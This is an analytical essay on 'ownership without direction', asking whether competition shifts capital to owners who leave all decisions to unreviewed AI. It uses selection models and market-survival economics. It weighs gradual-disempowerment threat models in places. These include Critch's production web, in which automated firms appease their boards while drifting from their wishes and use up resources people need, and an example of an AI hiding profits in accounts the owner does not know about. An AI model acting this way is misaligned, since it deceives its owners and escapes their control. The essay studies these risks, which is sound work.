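# Does competition favour owners who leave all decisions to AI? Ownership without direction

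## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Ownership without direction is a possible state of an economy run largely by AI, in which people still legally own the capital (the factories, land, software and shares that produce income) but few of them influence how it is used. One argument for expecting this is based on competition. Owners who leave every decision to AI may see their capital grow faster than owners who keep making decisions, and officials in charge of public assets may feel the same pressure from rival states.

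Suppose two women each own a trucking firm worth $10 million, and an AI system runs each firm. Ruth reviews her system's decisions every Friday, reverses a few, and delays the large ones until she understands them. Clara never reviews hers. Suppose the delays and reversals reduce Ruth's annual growth by two percentage points, so that her firm grows by 5 percent a year and Clara's by 7. (These numbers are invented, and much of the dispute is about the size of the real ones.) After fifty years Ruth's firm is worth about $115 million and Clara's about $295 million. Nobody has taken anything from Ruth, who is more than eleven times richer than she was, and a human has owned each firm throughout. But the share of their combined capital whose owner reviews the AI's decisions has fallen from 50 percent to 28 percent, and after a hundred years it is 13 percent.

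### Owning, deciding and directing

Ownership here means legal title to an asset, with the right to its income and the right to sell it. Philosophers usually mean more by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) explains that private property places each resource under the authority of a particular person, family or firm, who may decide what to do with it and may pass that right to someone else. Some legal theorists even see setting the agenda for a resource as the core of ownership. Clara still has the right to set an agenda but doesn't use it.

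An owner directs an outcome to the extent that it would have been different had she wanted something else. If both women came to dislike hauling live animals, Ruth would cancel the contracts on Friday. Clara's trucks might stop too, if her AI keeps track of what she cares about or if she would notice the cattle and replace the system. In that case she directs her firm without deciding anything. If the trucks would keep hauling cattle anyway, she does not direct it. Personal decision-making, where the owner makes or reviews the choices herself, is one way to direct. Another is to have a faithful delegate, meaning a human or AI agent that does what its principal wants and adjusts when her wishes change. A directing owner is anyone whose wishes still shape what the asset is used for, in either way.

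Under full delegation, which is Clara's arrangement, an AI system makes all decisions about the asset, including its goals and strategy, and the owner reviews none of them. This goes well beyond letting software set prices, and it is not yet normal even at the companies building the most advanced AI, where one would look for it first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports, from public sources, that people at these companies still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

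Philosophers have discussed the idea that a person can control what she does not decide. In *Capability and Freedom*, a defence of the economist Amartya Sen, Pettit (2001) separates direct control, where a person's choice settles the outcome, from indirect control, where what she would have chosen settles it. Sen's example is an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know she would refuse it. Pettit adds two conditions. The outcome must follow the person's preference, whatever that preference is, and it must not depend on the goodwill of whoever carries it out. Clara may not meet either condition. She wants money and her AI makes money, but she might get the same money from a system that ignored her preferences. And if the system follows her wishes only while it is disposed to, and she cannot replace it, Pettit would not call her preference decisive.

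*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from cybernetics and management theory. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably, or "setting and getting" goals for short. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it, because it will happen anyway. The paper also distinguishes the entity that sets goals from the system used to reach them, and an AI can be either. While Clara sets the goals, the AI is her system. If the AI sets them, it becomes an entity with its own goals, and what matters then is how well those goals fit hers. Control includes being able to change one's goals later. It also always belongs to someone at some level, so Ruth could lose control of freight rates and still control what kind of business she is in.

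The separation of ownership and control is one of three older terms that economists and lawyers use for related ideas. It means that shareholders own a company while managers run it, an arrangement that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described in large American corporations in 1932. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that corporate law encourages this separation because managers with discretion can respond to events that no one foresaw when writing the rules. It also predicts that owners could one day hand even the big-picture monitoring to machines.

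In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) argues that owning an asset means holding its residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open. A power plant owner who buys the coal mine next door can order cleaner coal and fire a mine manager who refuses. But Hart notes that buying the mine would be worth little if the manager were indispensable. An owner whose firm could not run without one particular AI would be in much the same position.

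The third term comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss learns enough to judge the available projects with probability *E*, and then picks her favourite. Otherwise she approves whatever her subordinate proposes, provided the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability *e*. So the subordinate has real authority in a fraction (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. In those cases the boss's expected profit is only a share *α* of what her favourite would earn her, where *α* measures how well their interests agree. Overloading or hurrying the boss lowers *E*, so she loses real authority while keeping her formal authority.

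This applies to Ruth as much as to Clara, because Ruth's Friday approvals matter only if she understands what she is approving. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and finds that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep signing off. Some owners who appear to keep the final say may therefore have already lost most of it, in which case the 28 percent in the example overstates how much capital owners direct.

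### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. People keep title to the capital.
2. Capital under full delegation grows faster than capital whose owners keep the final say.
3. Keeping the final say costs something every year.
4. The gap in growth persists, and few owners who have delegated take decisions back.
5. Full delegation ends direction.

**Conclusion:** the human share of capital holds, while directing owners become a small minority.

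"Minority" has to mean a minority by wealth. In the trucking example, half the owners still check their firms after a hundred years, so a count of owners would show no change.

Premises 2 and 3 are different claims. Premise 2 concerns the growth gap, which is the yearly growth rate of capital under full delegation minus that of capital whose owners keep the final say. For Ruth and Clara, the gap is two percentage points. It could have nothing to do with review. Owners who delegate might be bolder, or might have bought better systems, in which case Ruth could buy a better system too and keep her Friday reviews. Premise 3 ties the gap to the cost of review, which is whatever an owner loses in speed, money or quality by keeping the final say, and requires that cost to recur. If review had cost Ruth a tenth of her firm at the outset and nothing afterwards, she would hold 47 percent of the joint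 capital in every later year, and the rest of the argument would not follow.

Premise 4 concerns switching, an owner's move from keeping the final say to full delegation or back. Switching can help bring about the outcome the conclusion predicts, since Ruth may get tired of falling behind and give up her Fridays. It can also reverse that outcome, since Clara, or the daughter who inherits from her, may decide at $295 million to take the final say, and a large block of capital would then immediately have a directing owner again.

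Without premise 5, the other four premises show only that Clara's capital would outgrow Ruth's, and Clara could still be directing it. Premise 5 does not follow from the definitions. Full delegation concerns who makes the decisions, while direction concerns whose wishes make a difference, so an AI could make every decision and still be a faithful delegate if it chose the firm's goals by working out what Clara would want. Anyone who accepts premise 5 needs a reason to think that such delegates will be rare or unreliable, or that they will stop following an owner who has stopped talking to them.

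Property law and economic theory about who collects the returns to capital bear on premise 1. The natural test of premise 2 is to compare businesses that hand decisions to AI with businesses that don't. Experiments in which people may overrule an algorithm bear on premise 3, because they measure whether human corrections help or hurt. The long record of shareholders who left decisions to managers and funds shows how often owners take power back (premise 4) and how far agents drift from the wishes of owners who aren't watching (premise 5). Governments and armed forces are relevant to premises 3 and 4, because they can face fierce rivalry while their officials have strong reasons to keep a human in charge. Mathematical models can show how large the gap would have to be, and how rare switching back would have to be, for the conclusion to follow, but they can't establish any of the five premises.

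### Why the human share stays near 100 percent

The human share is the fraction of all capital to which people hold title, directly or through companies and funds. Where the law lets no AI own anything, this fraction is nearly 100 percent by definition. If an AI buys a truck with money an AI earned, for a purpose an AI chose, the truck belongs to the company in whose name the AI signed, and the company belongs to its shareholders. Some shareholders are themselves companies or funds, but the chain of ownership nearly always ends in people. The exceptions, such as foundations that have no owners, or state property if it is not counted as belonging to citizens, have little to do with AI.

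A human share of 99 percent is therefore no evidence that people direct anything, because the share would be the same in an economy full of Ruths as in one full of Claras. The share could begin to shift if the law changed, or if some legal form let a company run with no person behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the related prospects of AI-run corporations and a future in which AIs control a large part of the economy.

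People could also lose control of wealth while keeping legal title to all of it. Leakage is the part of newly created wealth that ends up under the control of AI systems rather than human owners. Under plain full delegation, Clara still collects her dividends and can sell the firm at any time. If the AI moved a tenth of each year's profit into accounts she did not know about, she would have a legal right to that money but could not use it. Counting legal titles would not reveal this loss, so premise 1 needs more support than current law can give it.

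### Where the argument comes from

Most of the material comes from two works, neither of which is mainly about owners. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells an explicitly hypothetical story about how companies stop checking an AI's work. At first people check its output carefully, but after months or years without a correction they stop, to save effort. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions finds that it can simply ask for a new campaign. Vaguer tasks require wider powers, so companies give the AI access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and authority to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist are "outcompeted".

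The story relies on a general account of selection, for which the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI agents and concludes that selfish ones will tend to prevail. If that is right, it is a reason to believe premise 5, since an agent shaped to spread itself is unlikely to be a faithful delegate. The conditions can also be applied to owners, who would have to differ in whether they keep the final say, stick to that habit from year to year, and see their capital grow at different rates as a result. Hendrycks doesn't argue that owners meet these conditions, and the step from firms to owners is a large one. If Ruth's firm loses to Clara's, Ruth can sell up and buy shares in Clara's. Her wealth then grows at the faster rate, but she no longer directs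 it. Competition has eliminated her firm without eliminating her as an owner, and owners direct less capital because she switched.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to the conclusion. The title refers to a loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no seizure of power. The paper argues that the economy serves people fairly well today partly because it depends on them: consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US output, and labour receives around 60 percent. AI weakens that dependence. Firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a "significant competitive disadvantage", and investors would move capital towards businesses that can copy their AI workers for the price of the computing. In the milder of two outcomes, called relative disempowerment, people may live well on capital income, government transfers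 or a basic income while their part in economic decisions shrinks.

That amounts to ownership without direction, though Kulveit and colleagues don't use the term. They don't explain which owners end up with the capital or estimate the growth gap. They expect AI systems to control a growing share of resources, but leave open whether the systems would also own them. They also suggest that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", which, taken literally, would make premise 1 false. Their consumer-spending figure points to a limit on the whole argument, because an owner who loses all say over her capital can keep some influence as a customer. Clara still spends her dividends, and firms that no human directs could still compete to sell her things.

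Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's later restatement of the argument, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is more useful on premise 4. They expect firms to replace human managers with AI through a series of small decisions that each save time or money, without anyone intending to give up authority. They also expect people to lose the skills they would need to take charge again, and switching the systems off to become more expensive. If so, Clara's daughter may want the firm back and be unable to run it. But the restatement is still an argument about competitors, and it gives no figures for how often owners would try to take their firms back.

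*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) does apply selection to people, but they compete in offspring, not capital. In its model, people who stay independent of AI have fewer children in ordinary generations, but only they reproduce in a generation when AI fails. If a similar failure destroyed three-fifths of Clara's unwatched firm in a single year, after forty-nine years of faster growth, Ruth would be ahead.

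## Formal models of selection among owners

A model with two kinds of owner shows how fast full delegation could crowd out owners who direct. People own all the capital in the model, so there is no leakage. The model assumes premise 5, because it counts every owner who keeps the final say as directing and no owner who delegates fully as directing.

### The two-type model

Suppose directing owners hold a share *r* of all capital. Their capital grows at a rate *g* a year, and capital under full delegation grows at *g* + *s*, where *s* is the growth gap. The ratio of directed to delegated capital, *r*/(1 − *r*), then falls at the rate *s*, regardless of *g*, and the directing owners' share falls by *sr*(1 − *r*) a year. This is selection in the strict sense because the share changes only through differences in growth, while each owner's habits stay the same.

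Owners can also change their habits. Each year a fraction *c* of directed capital goes over to full delegation, and a fraction *m* of delegated capital comes back, because an heir, a buyer or the original owner takes the final say. Switching away removes *cr* from the directing share, and switching back adds *m*(1 − *r*). The three flows together give

d*r*/d*t* = −*r*[*s*(1 − *r*) + *c*] + *m*(1 − *r*).

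Take selection alone first, with *c* and *m* at zero. The logarithm of the ratio then falls by *s* every year. If directing owners start with 95 percent, the ratio is 19 to 1, and they are down to half after ln(19)/*s* years. They are down to 1 percent when the ratio is 1 to 99, which takes ln(1881)/*s* years, because 19 × 99 = 1881. (For Ruth and Clara, who start level, the formula gives Ruth 27 percent after fifty years. The earlier figure of 28 percent comes from compounding once a year.)

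| Growth gap | Years until directing owners hold half | Years until they hold 1 percent | Share they keep for good if 1 percent of delegated capital returns each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 147 | 377 | 50 percent |
| 10 points | 29 | 75 | 10 percent |
| 30 points | 10 | 25 | 3 percent |

A two-point gap would have to last almost four centuries, despite changes in tax, law and technology, to reduce directing owners' share to 1 percent. A thirty-point gap would do so within a generation. The time needed also depends on the starting share. Full delegation is still rare, and if directing owners began with 99.9 percent, a ten-point gap would take 69 years rather than 29 to reduce their share to half.

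The growth of total capital also limits how fast selection can work, whatever the gap. If directing owners' share of all capital falls from 95 percent to 1 percent without them getting any poorer, total capital must grow at least 95-fold, which takes 154 years at 3 percent a year. So selection alone can be quick only if the whole economy grows very fast or if directing owners lose money in absolute terms, which Ruth never does.

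### Switching away and switching back

Suppose that delegated capital grows no faster than any other (*s* = 0), and that each year the owners of 2 percent of directed capital give up the final say and never take it back. Directing owners then hold half of all capital after 32 years and 1 percent after 228. This decline involves no selection, yet it is faster than the decline under a two-point growth gap.

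The difference is largest at the beginning. When directing owners hold 95 percent, a two-point gap lowers their share by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, because there is little delegated capital to outgrow theirs. Switching at 2 percent a year lowers it by 1.9 points. A fast early fall in the directing share would therefore suggest switching. Competition might still be the cause if owners switch because they see others getting ahead, but they might also switch because reviewing decisions is tedious, as in Hendrycks's story of companies that stop checking to save effort.

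Even a low rate of switching back preserves a share for directing owners. With *c* at zero, the equation becomes d*r*/d*t* = (1 − *r*)(*m* − *sr*), so the directing share falls only until it reaches *m*/*s*. If 1 percent of delegated capital switches back each year and the gap is ten percentage points, directing owners permanently keep a tenth of all capital. If *m* is at least as large as *s*, full delegation dies out. The rate of switching back would reach 1 percent a year if capital passed to heirs every thirty years and only three in ten heirs took back the final say.

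When capital switches in both directions and the growth gap is large, the return rate still matters most. With a ten-point gap, if 2 percent of directed capital leaves each year and 1 percent of delegated capital returns, the directing share settles at 8 percent. Halving the outflow rate raises that share only to 9 percent, while doubling the return rate raises it to 16 percent. The conclusion that directing owners become a *small* minority therefore depends at least as much on premise 4, that few owners take decisions back, as on the size of the growth gap. *s* has to be a yearly gap, because a one-off cost of review would lower *r* only once.

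Relaxing premise 5 sets a minimum on the share of all capital that people direct. If a quarter of delegated capital had faithful delegates and grew as fast as the rest, that share would never fall below a quarter, however small *r* became.

### Spending, and counting people instead of money

Capital grows by what it earns minus what its owner spends. Suppose a directing owner earns 8 percent and spends 1 percent of her capital each year, while a delegating owner earns 10 percent and spends 4. The directing owner's capital grows by 7 percent and the delegating owner's by 6, so the growth gap is minus one point. The directing owner slowly comes to hold most of the capital, even though she earns a lower return. Evidence that AI earns higher returns is therefore not evidence for premise 2 until we also know how much each kind of owner spends.

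All these shares are shares of capital, and the shares of owners can be very different. If ninety-nine people direct $1 million each and one person has delegated $9.9 billion, directing owners are 99 percent of owners but hold 1 percent of the wealth. Selection widens the gap between the two measures, while switching changes both. The smooth rates *c* and *m* also describe events poorly when ownership is very concentrated, because one heir to the $9.9 billion could suddenly reverse the result by choosing to direct it.

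### When wealth goes to the better decision-maker

Economists have argued since 1950 about a related question, whether competition moves wealth to the firms and investors who decide best. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive by making profits, no matter how or why they make them. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller chose wisely. Firms also only need to do better than their actual competitors. So an AI that wasn't good at running a trucking firm could still put Clara ahead, as long as it was better at it than Ruth.

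Alchian was just as interested in luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the early leader's opponent catches up. After ten years, more than a hundred pairs are still playing. Among a great many owners, some who delegate will stay ahead for decades by chance, and their success wouldn't show whether delegation helps.

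Milton Friedman made a bolder claim in 1953, which *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes. He argued that businesses that act as if they were maximising returns prosper and expand, while others lose resources and can survive only if somebody adds money from outside. That exception covers quite a lot of owners, since a family with other income or a state with tax revenue can keep funding a business that it insists on running itself.

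Later work found that Friedman's claim holds under some conditions and fails under others. The strategy with the highest average return is often not the one that grows fastest. An AI that gains 60 percent in good years and loses 40 percent in bad ones, with even odds, has an average return of 10 percent, yet a good year followed by a bad one turns a dollar into 96 cents. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes their 1992 result that a trader whose rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share ends up with all the wealth. It also reports Dutta and Radner's finding that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt. Such firms pay out so much that a run of bad years bankrupts them. An AI instructed to maximise Clara's expected dividends would be in the same position.

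Accuracy does win in one important case. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied investors who choose how much to save and who are equally patient. If some of them have correct beliefs, only investors with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy with complete markets, meaning that people can bet on every possible event, and found that survival there depends entirely on patience and beliefs. Taste for risk makes no difference. A companion paper, Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), combines the two in a survival index for a world where the same odds apply every year:

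index = log *β* − Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

Here *β* is the discount factor, the weight an investor gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. For each possible outcome, *p* is the true probability and *q* is the investor's estimate. The sum over outcomes measures how wrong her estimates are. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

Suppose two investors bet every year on a fair coin, and one of them thinks it comes up heads 60 percent of the time. If they are equally patient, her mistake costs her about 2 percent a year relative to the other investor, almost exactly what Friday reviews cost Ruth. But if the accurate investor spends 5 percent of her wealth each year (a discount factor of 0.95, given the logarithmic utility that Blume and Easley use in their main example) and the mistaken one spends 2 percent, the mistaken investor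 has the higher index and ends up with all the money. This is the same arithmetic of return minus spending as before, and the difference between the two indices is the growth gap *s*.

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which compares investors who learn in different ways, an investor survives if her share of wealth stays above some positive constant in the long run, and vanishes if it goes to zero. Owners who do not leave all decisions to AI would therefore survive if they kept a tenth of all capital. The argument about ownership without direction could still hold, because it requires only that they become a small minority.

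### When it doesn't

Markets in which people cannot bet on everything may reward mistakes. Blume and Easley give an example with two investors who can buy only one asset. One correctly expects her money to double each period. The other expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate investor cannot bet against that error, and in ten periods her share of their joint wealth falls from half to less than 2 percent. Clara could outgrow Ruth in the same way. If she overestimates what her AI will earn and therefore reinvests more, her firm grows faster even if the AI's decisions are no better than Ruth's. The growth gap would then not show that Ruth's reviews cost her money.

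The theorems on complete markets also assume that total output stays within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley show that if the economy grows without limit, investors' preferences again affect who survives. Investors who are more willing to put off consumption gain an advantage, which increases with the rate of growth. The argument about AI usually comes with a forecast of very fast growth, so the simple version of the survival index is a poor guide to it.

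Selection can also fail because investors die. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market that new people keep entering as old ones die. Accurate investors die before their accuracy has paid off, and the richest people at any moment are those whose bold bets happened to succeed. The return rate *m* has a similar effect in the two-type model, because it breaks up advantages that would otherwise compound for centuries. But an AI does not die with its owner, so an heir who does nothing leaves Clara's system in charge. Inheritance helps directing owners only if heirs reconsider the arrangement.

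The sharpest dispute concerns "noise traders", investors who act on worthless information. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, modelled traders who underestimate risk and so take too much of it. In the model, these traders earn higher average returns than rational investors and will almost certainly come to hold a large share of all wealth, even though they also consume more. The typical noise trader's share shrinks, but a lucky few grow rich fast enough to raise the group's total share. Blume and Easley reply that this result requires infinitely many traders. They show that in any finite population the whole group's share tends to zero over time.

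De Long and colleagues' version assumes infinitely many traders, while the opposing one assumes infinitely many years. For owners over the next half-century, De Long and colleagues' version may be closer. If a million owners used AIs like the one above, which gains 60 percent or loses 40, and their luck was independent, their combined capital would still be growing at close to 10 percent a year after fifty years, although about two-thirds of them would be poorer than when they started. Delegated capital as a whole could then outgrow Ruth's steady 5 percent while most delegating owners did worse than Ruth. If they all used the same AI and it made the same mistakes everywhere, they would have their bad years together, with no lucky few to make up for the rest, and their combined capital would most likely shrink.

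De Long and colleagues also assume that noise traders do not affect prices, and a constant *s* similarly assumes that the mix of owners does not affect the growth gap. Blume and Easley point out in their 2007 survey that a firm's profitability depends on which other firms have capital, so an efficient firm can even lose out to inefficient ones. Part of Clara's advantage, for example, might come from beating slower competitors to a contract, and that part would disappear once everyone was as fast as she is. If the gap starts at ten points and shrinks in proportion to the directing share, that share falls to half after 37 years, not much later than under a constant gap. But it takes about 1,012 years to fall to 1 percent, compared with 75 under a constant gap. If instead delegating owners gain from scale or from dealing with one another, the gap widens as they spread and the last directing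 owners disappear quickly. Selection theory gives no basis for predicting which of these to expect from AI.

### Imitation and models of delegation to AI

Alchian thought that firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because imitation offers "relief from the necessity of really making decisions". Owners might switch to Clara's approach for the same reason, even if her success had nothing to do with the AI. Good capital markets would speed up switching. Blume and Easley note that if investors could trade freely and judged firms correctly, they would never fund the badly run ones, and selection among firms would be immediate. In the two-type model, this selection would mostly be switching, because investors would move their money from Ruth's firm to Clara's long before Clara's had outgrown it.

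Evolutionary models of delegation to AI are mainly about this kind of change in behaviour. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five ways of using AI, from working through every answer oneself to accepting answers by default. Users switch between them depending on how much they trust the system, how visible its errors are and how tiring it is to check. Some start to delegate, notice mistakes and go back to checking important matters. Others care mostly about output, stop checking, and notice errors late or not at all. Each person's choice makes sense for them, but together these choices lower everyone's standards of evidence, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Hila expects that escaping it will require rules and shared norms.

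The model is conceptual, with no estimated rates, and the users it describes are people at work, not owners of capital. Still, *c* and *m* might depend on factors it describes, with tiring reviews raising *c* and visible errors raising *m*. If so, better AI would hurt directing owners in two ways, by widening the growth gap and by giving delegating owners fewer reasons to return. AI whose errors were only harder to see would also lower *m*, even though it would not raise anyone's earnings.

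Some experimental evidence suggests that people want to go back to making decisions themselves even when delegation works. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews games in which a group must reach a common target or risk a loss. Groups did better when players handed their moves to a ready-made or self-programmed agent, and in an evolutionary model of the game, choosing a ready-made agent was most beneficial in the long run. This is probably because delegating commits players to a strategy, so they cannot change course in anger halfway through. Yet individual winnings were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. The stakes were small and the agents simple, so the result is weak evidence of how an owner would feel about a firm that had made her rich.

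Models of this kind often use the replicator equation, in which a behaviour spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The two-type model has the same form when *c* and *m* are zero. Blume and Easley sharply criticise the equation's use for social learning, where they suspect that people choose it because it has a tradition in game theory. Their objection applies to any claim that owners will *imitate* one another at the speed given by the selection term *sr*(1 − *r*), because *c* depends on how people behave and could be much higher or lower than the growth gap suggests. It doesn't affect the selection term itself, which is just arithmetic for fortunes that grow at different rates.

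Selection may also preserve some independence, but too little. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, AI failures spare only the people who can manage without AI, yet natural selection can still favour less independence than people need to keep control of it. The paper suggests that institutions may have to maintain the extra independence. For owners, the equivalent would be a rule that returns the final say to a person at set times, such as a required review whenever a firm changes hands. Such a rule would raise *m* directly, and with a ten-point gap, each extra percentage point of *m* would add roughly ten percentage points to the share of capital that directing owners keep.

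## The theoretical dispute over whether keeping the final say is costly

The two-type model assumes the growth gap. Much of the disagreement about ownership without direction is over whether any gap would remain once owners could get an AI that really works for them. If keeping the final say barely slows an owner's growth, premise 3 fails. If an AI that nobody checks still does what its owner wants, premise 5 fails, and full delegation could spread through the whole economy without any loss of direction. AI researchers have argued about both points for years, mostly in informal essays with invented examples, so their conclusions depend heavily on what each example assumes.

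### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which firms come to run themselves. Software companies sell "management assistants" that read a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Soon it replaces some chief executives, and firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated firms in construction, materials, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their goods are so cheap that it is hard to make a legal case against the firms. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the firms use up the farmland, water and oxygen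 that people need.

Critch tells the story three times. In the second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the third, banks automate along with everyone else, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose importance. All three end the same way, because the pressure to produce more does not depend on who gives in to it first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one walker wanders off for a while. On this view, a single scrupulous board would make no difference, because its rivals would take its business.

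Owners lose direction when they stop correcting the AI in order to keep up with rivals. A board might meet its automated chief executive every month to correct it. The meetings keep the AI close to what the board wants, but a rival that has dropped them closes its deals sooner. The board therefore tells the AI to carry on without meetings, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes. Every board would prefer that all boards kept their meetings, but any board that kept them alone would fall behind. The slowness of the meetings is the yearly cost in premise 3, and the drift that follows is premise 5.

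A critic can accept all of the automation and still reject the story's ending. A firm run by a faithful delegate can automate just as fully, join the same web of trades and invest just as efficiently. The only difference is that its proceeds go wherever the shareholders want. It is hard to see why such a firm would become unable to pay its shareholders, or why its AI would secure electricity for the factories but neglect oxygen for the owners. On this view, an executive that keeps the board content from month to month while drifting away from what the board wants was never a faithful delegate. The story would then be about badly built AI, and competition would matter mainly because it tempts owners to use such AI too early.

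One answer to the critic is that faithfulness comes in degrees. If each handover from one AI to its successor preserved 99.99 percent of an owner's wishes, 37 percent would survive ten thousand handovers and practically nothing would survive a million. This assumes that errors only accumulate, which would be false if an AI could notice and repair its predecessor's mistakes. Another answer is that the boards have failed to agree to slow down together, and faithful AIs may not reach that agreement for them. An AI can get its own board the best result available, given what the other boards do, without being able to make them all slow down, which competition law might forbid anyway. This second answer can't be used to support premise 3 because it assumes it, since the boards would have nothing to bargain over if the meetings cost nothing.

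A defender of the story can rightly add that wealth gradually collects with owners who only want more of it, because everybody else spends some of theirs on things like their children or clean water. But the effect can be small. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of what they earn, one reinvests 95 percent, and capital grows in proportion to what its owner reinvests. By the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, that one owner's share has fallen by just under a third. This takes about three centuries at 3 percent growth a year, or 35 years at 30 percent. Her spending reduces her share whether or not she reviews her AI's decisions, so the decline doesn't show whether review puts her at a disadvantage.

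### Paying once or paying every year

Another thought experiment supports premise 3 more directly. Two teams, each made up of people and an AI, compete for power, and whichever has more at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by then. The people in team B ask for the same thing, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. Adding a condition to a maximisation problem can never raise the maximum, so team A does at least as well. If the condition makes team B any less powerful, team A survives, and its people may no longer be in charge.

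The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the set-up, and a critic would change three things. First, in most markets a team that has a bad week keeps nearly all its capital, so what matters is how much team B loses and whether it loses that much again the next week. Second, team B can ask its AI to maximise the power its people can expect to hold, instead of guaranteeing that they stay in charge, which allows the AI to take sensible risks. Third, the teams would rarely start level. Suppose that team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead.

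If faithful AI is already available, team B's AI can pursue power now, exactly as team A's does, and ask its people later what to do with it. Team B then wins almost half the time, even if the winner takes everything. If faithful AI isn't available, team B spends a month on safety work that team A skips, which gives it an even chance of ending up with an AI that serves its people. Team B stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 2/6, so the chance that its people end up in control is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. The delay and the risk that the safety work fails have together cut that chance from about 1/2 to 1/6.

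The numbers are made up, and a fall to a third of the original chance is a severe loss, but team B suffers it only once. If it had to repeat the race with every new generation of AI, its chance of winning five in a row would be 1 in 243, even if the safety work never failed. Both sides accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether the extra work ever ends.

The same difference appears when both groups survive and only their shares of capital change. Suppose they start level, and that keeping people in charge costs one group a fraction *k*₁ of its relative position in the first year, *k*₂ in the second, and so on. After *n* years, the ratio of its capital to the other group's is

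(1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂) … (1 − *k*ₙ).

| Cost of keeping people in charge | Share of capital after 10 years | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, once | 47 percent | Stays at 47 percent |
| 10 percent every year | 26 percent | Falls to zero (0.5 percent after 50 years) |
| 10 percent, then half as much each year | 45 percent | Stays at about 45 percent |
| 10 percent, then 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on | 43 percent | Falls to zero, but is still 32 percent after 1,000 years |

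The careful group's share goes to zero only if its yearly costs add up to an infinite total, so premise 3 needs more than a recurring cost. A cost that halves every year recurs forever, but it leaves the group nearly as well off as a one-time cost would. For the conclusion to follow within a lifetime, the yearly cost has to stay roughly constant or fall very slowly.

Those who expect a one-time cost think that sufficiently faithful AI will do most of the work of making its successors faithful. Those who expect a permanent cost put more weight on assurance, the evidence that a system is faithful. An owner who has a faithful delegate but can't tell must keep checking it, while a rival who switches the system on because it seems fine avoids that cost. Better AI does not obviously make assurance cheaper, since the systems to be checked also become more complicated.

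The cost of review is also separate from the cost of employing people, though the two are easily confused. Suppose one firm pays a worker $5,000 a month and spends another $5,000 on five AI workers, while a second firm spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. An investor would choose the second. The example shows that people lose their jobs, but it leaves out the owners of both firms, either of whom might be directing hers. An owner's attention is a trivial expense for a large company. Her delays cost more, especially when growth is fast. If Ruth's firm stands still for one week a year while she decides, it loses about 0.1 percent relative to its rivals when all firms are growing at 5 percent a year, and 1.3 percent when they are doubling in size each year. She can avoid most of this loss by letting the AI act on its best guess and correcting it afterwards, but only for decisions that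 can be undone.

### Copying the unwatched AI

The claim that a careful owner could keep up is called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if going second. Both players would be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

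Christiano (2019) applies the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is something like money in the bank, which people can use for whatever they later decide they want. If the assumption holds, a faithful AI could do for Ruth anything that Clara's unwatched AI does to grow, and the growth gap would be close to zero.

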